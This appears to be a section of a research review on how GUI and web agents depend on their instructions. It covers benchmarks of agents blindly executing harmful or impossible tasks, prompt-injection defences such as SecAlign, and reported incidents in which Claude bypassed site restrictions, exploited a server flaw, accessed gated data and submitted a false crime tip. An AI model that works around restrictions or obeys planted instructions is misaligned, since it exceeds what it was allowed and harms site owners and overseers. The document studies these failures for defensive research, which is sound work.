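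Recent agents do respond to additions to their instructions. *Learn from Move* (2026) added two sentences to the instruction for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one telling it to explore before trying to solve the task and the other saying that the environment was egocentric, or seen from a first-person viewpoint. Successes rose from 28 to 41 on the same 50 episodes of the Ten-Choice task, and the success rate on a dragging task rose by 20 points. An agent that ignored its instruction would not have improved like this. But both sentences gave helpful advice and neither asked for a different outcome, so the experiment doesn't show what the agent would do if the request conflicted with what the screen suggested.

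Specialised training may weaken an agent's response to instructions. *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (2025) reports that four small agents trained to use graphical interfaces became worse at following instructions on unfamiliar Chinese tasks, while the paper's own model did not. That would fit the damage narrow fine-tuning did to SmolLM3.

### Tasks written backwards from behaviour

Human demonstrations are expensive, so *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) has an agent explore a website first, and a language model then writes an instruction that the exploration would have satisfied. Exploring first is meant to address two problems with having a language model invent tasks for an agent to attempt. The model may invent tasks that the site doesn't allow, such as deleting somebody else's post, and it can't write tasks about anything it hasn't seen. Speaker models in navigation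 research similarly wrote instructions for unused paths.

Each exploration starts with a description of an imaginary user, which makes the agent's behaviour more varied. After every four actions, a language model summarises what has changed and writes an instruction to match everything done so far. The same model, given a different prompt, then judges whether the changes fulfil that instruction. If they do, the instruction and the steps so far become a demonstration and the agent carries on, for up to 40 actions; otherwise the exploration ends. Murty and colleagues reason that a complex task usually consists of simpler ones, so an exploration that makes no sense after eight steps is unlikely to make sense after twenty.

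This gives one screen several instructions, but at first the actions differ little between them. Suppose the agent searches for running shoes in its first four actions, opens a product page in the next four, and adds the shoes to the basket in the last four. Each of the first four screens now has three instructions: find running shoes, show the details of a pair, and buy a pair. The recorded action on each of those screens is the same for all three, so the instruction adds no information about the action there. The tasks diverge only after the fourth action, when the first task is already complete. CAST has the same limitation in the frames before its robot reaches a branch.

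A later step can add contrast, so that two instructions can lead to different actions on the same screen. Because the exploration had no goal, its actions may be poor ways to carry out the instruction the model wrote afterwards. An agent therefore looks at each recorded screen again with the new instruction and writes a better action. However, the next recorded page still comes from the old action. Murty and colleagues partly make up for this by also running each instruction twice from the start and keeping the best of the three attempts.

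OS-Genesis, a late-2024 method for phone and web agents, relies more heavily on fresh runs. It derives tasks from short interactions, then has an agent carry out each task, so the recorded pages come from an attempt at that task.

The strongest contrast probably comes from the first page, where many explorations begin. Murty and colleagues sorted each site's instructions by purpose. On average, the instructions were as varied as if they were spread evenly over 13.5 purposes on sites hosted for research and 16.2 on live sites. If all of these purposes are possible from the home page, H(ℓ | v) there is roughly 3.8 to 4.0 bits, slightly more than in LIBERO's Goal suite. It must fall as the agent moves deeper into the site.

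Llama 3.1 70B filled every role in collecting about 10,000 demonstrations from 20 websites, and the 8-billion-parameter version was fine-tuned on them. Its success rate rose from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted sites, and from 4.4% to 35.2% on WebVoyager, which uses live sites. The 16.3% and 35.2% figures come from models trained on different sites. These rates are far below those of current agents, but the smaller controlled comparison is still useful.

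| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Eight tasks on synthetic web pages | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1.0% |
| Invented instructions, then attempts | 28% | 4.2% |
| Instructions written backwards, then new attempts | 36% | 6.0% |
| Instructions written backwards, with the original explorations | 48% | 7.2% |

Instructions written afterwards to describe an agent's explorations worked better than invented ones, even when an agent had to attempt them afresh, and using the original explorations improved results further. But the scores don't show how much the agent depends on its instruction, because learning how the sites work would also raise them. In failed runs, Murty and colleagues mostly found repeated steps, loops and trouble extracting information from tables, which suggest a lack of skill.

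Instructions in this kind of data are always feasible because they describe what the agent has just done. An agent trained only on such examples never sees a request that it should decline or question. *Go-Browse* (2025), a later exploration-based method, gives its agent an action for reporting that an instruction is infeasible, but the action is of little use unless the agent learns when to take it.

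### Following too readily

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call the resulting behaviour blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Despite the similar names, this is nearly the opposite of the failure of an "instruction-blind" agent, which depends too little on its instruction rather than too little on everything else.

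The BLIND-ACT benchmark has 90 tasks on a simulated Ubuntu desktop. In 30 of them, a harmless request becomes harmful in context. For example, the user asks the agent to post the contents of a text file as a comment, and the file contains a threat. Another 30 leave out important information. The user might ask the agent to run the script that tidies a folder when there are two scripts, one of which deletes everything. The last 30 ask for something contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, or creating a 20,000 GB swap partition.

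A language model judged whether each agent showed the intention to go ahead with the task and whether it did so. Averaged over nine models, agents showed the intention in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention, at 63.3%, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 95.5%, and GPT-5 was at 85.5%. Two small models intended harmful actions as often as the others but were less able to complete them, so they had the lowest rate of carrying them out, at about 20%. On the partition of impossible tasks, some agents turned to terminal commands after the ordinary settings failed, and a few runs left the machine unable to start.

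These rates don't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The judge was also slightly too strict. In 48 runs that people checked, about 9% of its findings of blind goal-directedness were wrong, and it missed no real cases. If it made similar errors throughout, the true average would be nearer 73%.

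Some of this may not be excessive obedience. An agent that gives everyone access to confidential files takes the action named in its instruction but ignores the stated purpose, so it arguably uses the instruction too little. An agent that guesses which script to run is filling a gap in its instruction. Asking the agents to consider safety, feasibility and context, or to reflect before acting, reduced the problem, but much of it remained.

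### One screen, two instructions

*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) presents ConflictGUI, the closest benchmark to an instruction swap on a screen. It pairs screenshots from existing phone-agent datasets with both their original instructions and altered ones that each contain exactly one conflict. Some altered instructions contradict themselves, such as one to save a file by pressing the delete button. Others conflict with the screen, such as one to press the red button when all the buttons are blue. The agent should take the recorded action when given the original instruction, and stop and report failure when given the altered one.

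The test set has 1,800 feasible instructions, 822 that contradict themselves and 874 that conflict with the screen. Huang and colleagues ran each model without and then with an added prompt to check feasibility first and stop if it found a conflict. Each cell shows the two success rates in that order. The first four models are specialised for screen tasks.

| Model | Feasible | Contradicts itself | Conflicts with the screen |
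|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84%, 84% | 0%, 1% | 0%, 1% |
| UI-Venus 1.5 8B | 75%, 74% | 1%, 2% | 2%, 4% |
| OS-Atlas Base | 60%, 54% | 4%, 7% | 3%, 7% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 78%, 77% | 5%, 24% | 5%, 24% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 75%, 73% | 10%, 35% | 7%, 28% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 74%, 73% | 10%, 39% | 13%, 42% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77%, 77% | 9%, 47% | 7%, 37% |
| GLM-4.5V | 74%, 78% | 14%, 30% | 4%, 23% |
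| GPT-5 | 76%, 76% | 4%, 51% | 1%, 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70%, 67% | 31%, 59% | 12%, 42% |

Without the prompt, nearly all the models almost always acted when they should have stopped. An agent that always stopped would be right on 48.5% of the whole test set, while the best of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 46.2% without the prompt. A combined score is therefore not very informative, and an agent needs to do well on both halves of each pair.

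GPT-5's results suggest that it could already detect about half of the conflicts but didn't look for them, or didn't act on them, until prompted to. Huang and colleagues also found agents that mentioned a conflict in their reasoning and then went ahead anyway, much as Hermes 4 recognised that it should answer "USA" but wrote "EU".

The contrast between the two groups of models is perhaps the best evidence that screen agents can develop something like the robots' problem. The added prompt raised the general models' success on conflicts by 15 to 47 points, but the specialists' by at most 19 points and AgentCPM-GUI's by less than one. AgentCPM-GUI was also the best model on feasible tasks, so its actions very probably depend on the task it receives. They seem not to depend on the standing instruction around the task. If every training example has the same standing instruction, an agent can fit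 the data without using that instruction. This explanation is only a guess for these particular models, which also differ in size and in the models they started from. Fine-tuning one general model on screen data, with and without varied standing instructions, would test it properly.

Huang and colleagues' own remedy, ConflictGuard, keeps the prompt and adds a correction to the model's internal activations. They first run the model on both instructions for the same screen and find the main direction, d, in which its activations differ. Then they run it on feasible tasks with two ready-made responses, one that stops and one that clicks, and find the direction, v, that leads from clicking to stopping. At run time the activations h become

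h′ = h + mαv

where α sets the strength. The switch m is 1 if the activations resemble d closely enough and 0 otherwise. (There are two versions of d, one for each kind of conflict, and either can turn the switch on.) Without the switch, the correction would push the agent to stop on every task.

The prompt alone raised average success across five models by 22 points on instructions that contradict themselves and 20 points on those that conflict with the screen. The full method raised it by 50 and 54 points, but lowered success on feasible tasks by about 3 points. With the full method, UI-Venus, which the prompt had hardly affected, reached 44% and 67%. Like guidance for robots, the method changes what a model does without retraining it, but the direction it adds is always towards stopping, so it can't help an agent choose between two feasible tasks.

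Corrections of this kind can also be fragile. Aghzal and colleagues used a similar one to stop their agent from choosing actions that weren't on the list of allowed actions. It fixed 85% of the invalid choices and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, but lost much of its effect when they changed the list's text format.

The paired screens could also serve as training data. Each pair shows the same page with two instructions and two correct actions, which is the crossed structure that IOPO uses, so a model could not minimize the loss by always acting or always stopping.

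### Which instruction to depend on

A web page or an email may also contain instructions, and an agent that treats them as the user's can end up doing what whoever wrote them wants. To avoid this, the agent has to depend on the user's instructions specifically, since depending more on instructions in general doesn't help.

SecAlign, a method from 2024, uses DPO on preference pairs to train a model to follow the user's instruction rather than one that somebody else has planted in the data. Each prompt contains the user's instruction and data with a planted instruction, and its format marks where the user's instruction ends and the data begin. The chosen response answers the user, and the rejected response answers the planted instruction.

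Both responses in such a pair follow an instruction in the prompt, so the model can't tell them apart just by attending to instructions. Its output should depend on the user's instruction and not on the planted one. Mu and colleagues did something similar for system prompts, using responses to a different system prompt as negatives.

A model can still fit a single preference pair by learning a shortcut. Suppose the user asks for a translation of a page and the page contains a request for a summary. The translation is the chosen response, so the model could fit this example by preferring translations. If a second example swaps the two requests, the summary becomes the chosen response. The type of task then no longer predicts the label, but the source of each request does. The model could still learn to obey whichever instruction comes first, which fails when an application puts the data before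 the user's request.

The harder problem is that data often should affect what an agent does. In BLIND-ACT's example with the threat, the file contains no orders, but its contents are the reason the agent shouldn't post it. A user may also ask an agent to follow the installation steps on a page, which makes those steps part of the task. An agent trained to disregard everything that doesn't come from the user would do worse in both cases. The decoding rule that weighs a document by the model's confidence doesn't help either, since a planted instruction can be clear. The agent needs to use data as evidence about what to do, while taking orders only from the user or from text the user has referred it to.

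Restrictions raise the same problem, and current agents still sometimes handle them badly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around its page-fetching tool's limits. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these actions much less serious than the security incidents it reported in July and September. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

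An agent that finds a way past a fee is still pursuing its task, but it treats the restriction as an obstacle when it should have stopped or asked. Agents in BLIND-ACT behaved similarly when they tried one command after another to create an impossible partition, although nobody has shown that the causes are the same. If they are, training an agent to depend more strongly on the user's request could make such behaviour more common, unless the training data also include requests the agent should not complete.

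Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Filling in a form on the page arguably followed the instruction, so a better grasp of it might have helped little. Murty and colleagues also had agents explore live websites to produce tasks, but had prohibited them from logging in or submitting any content there.
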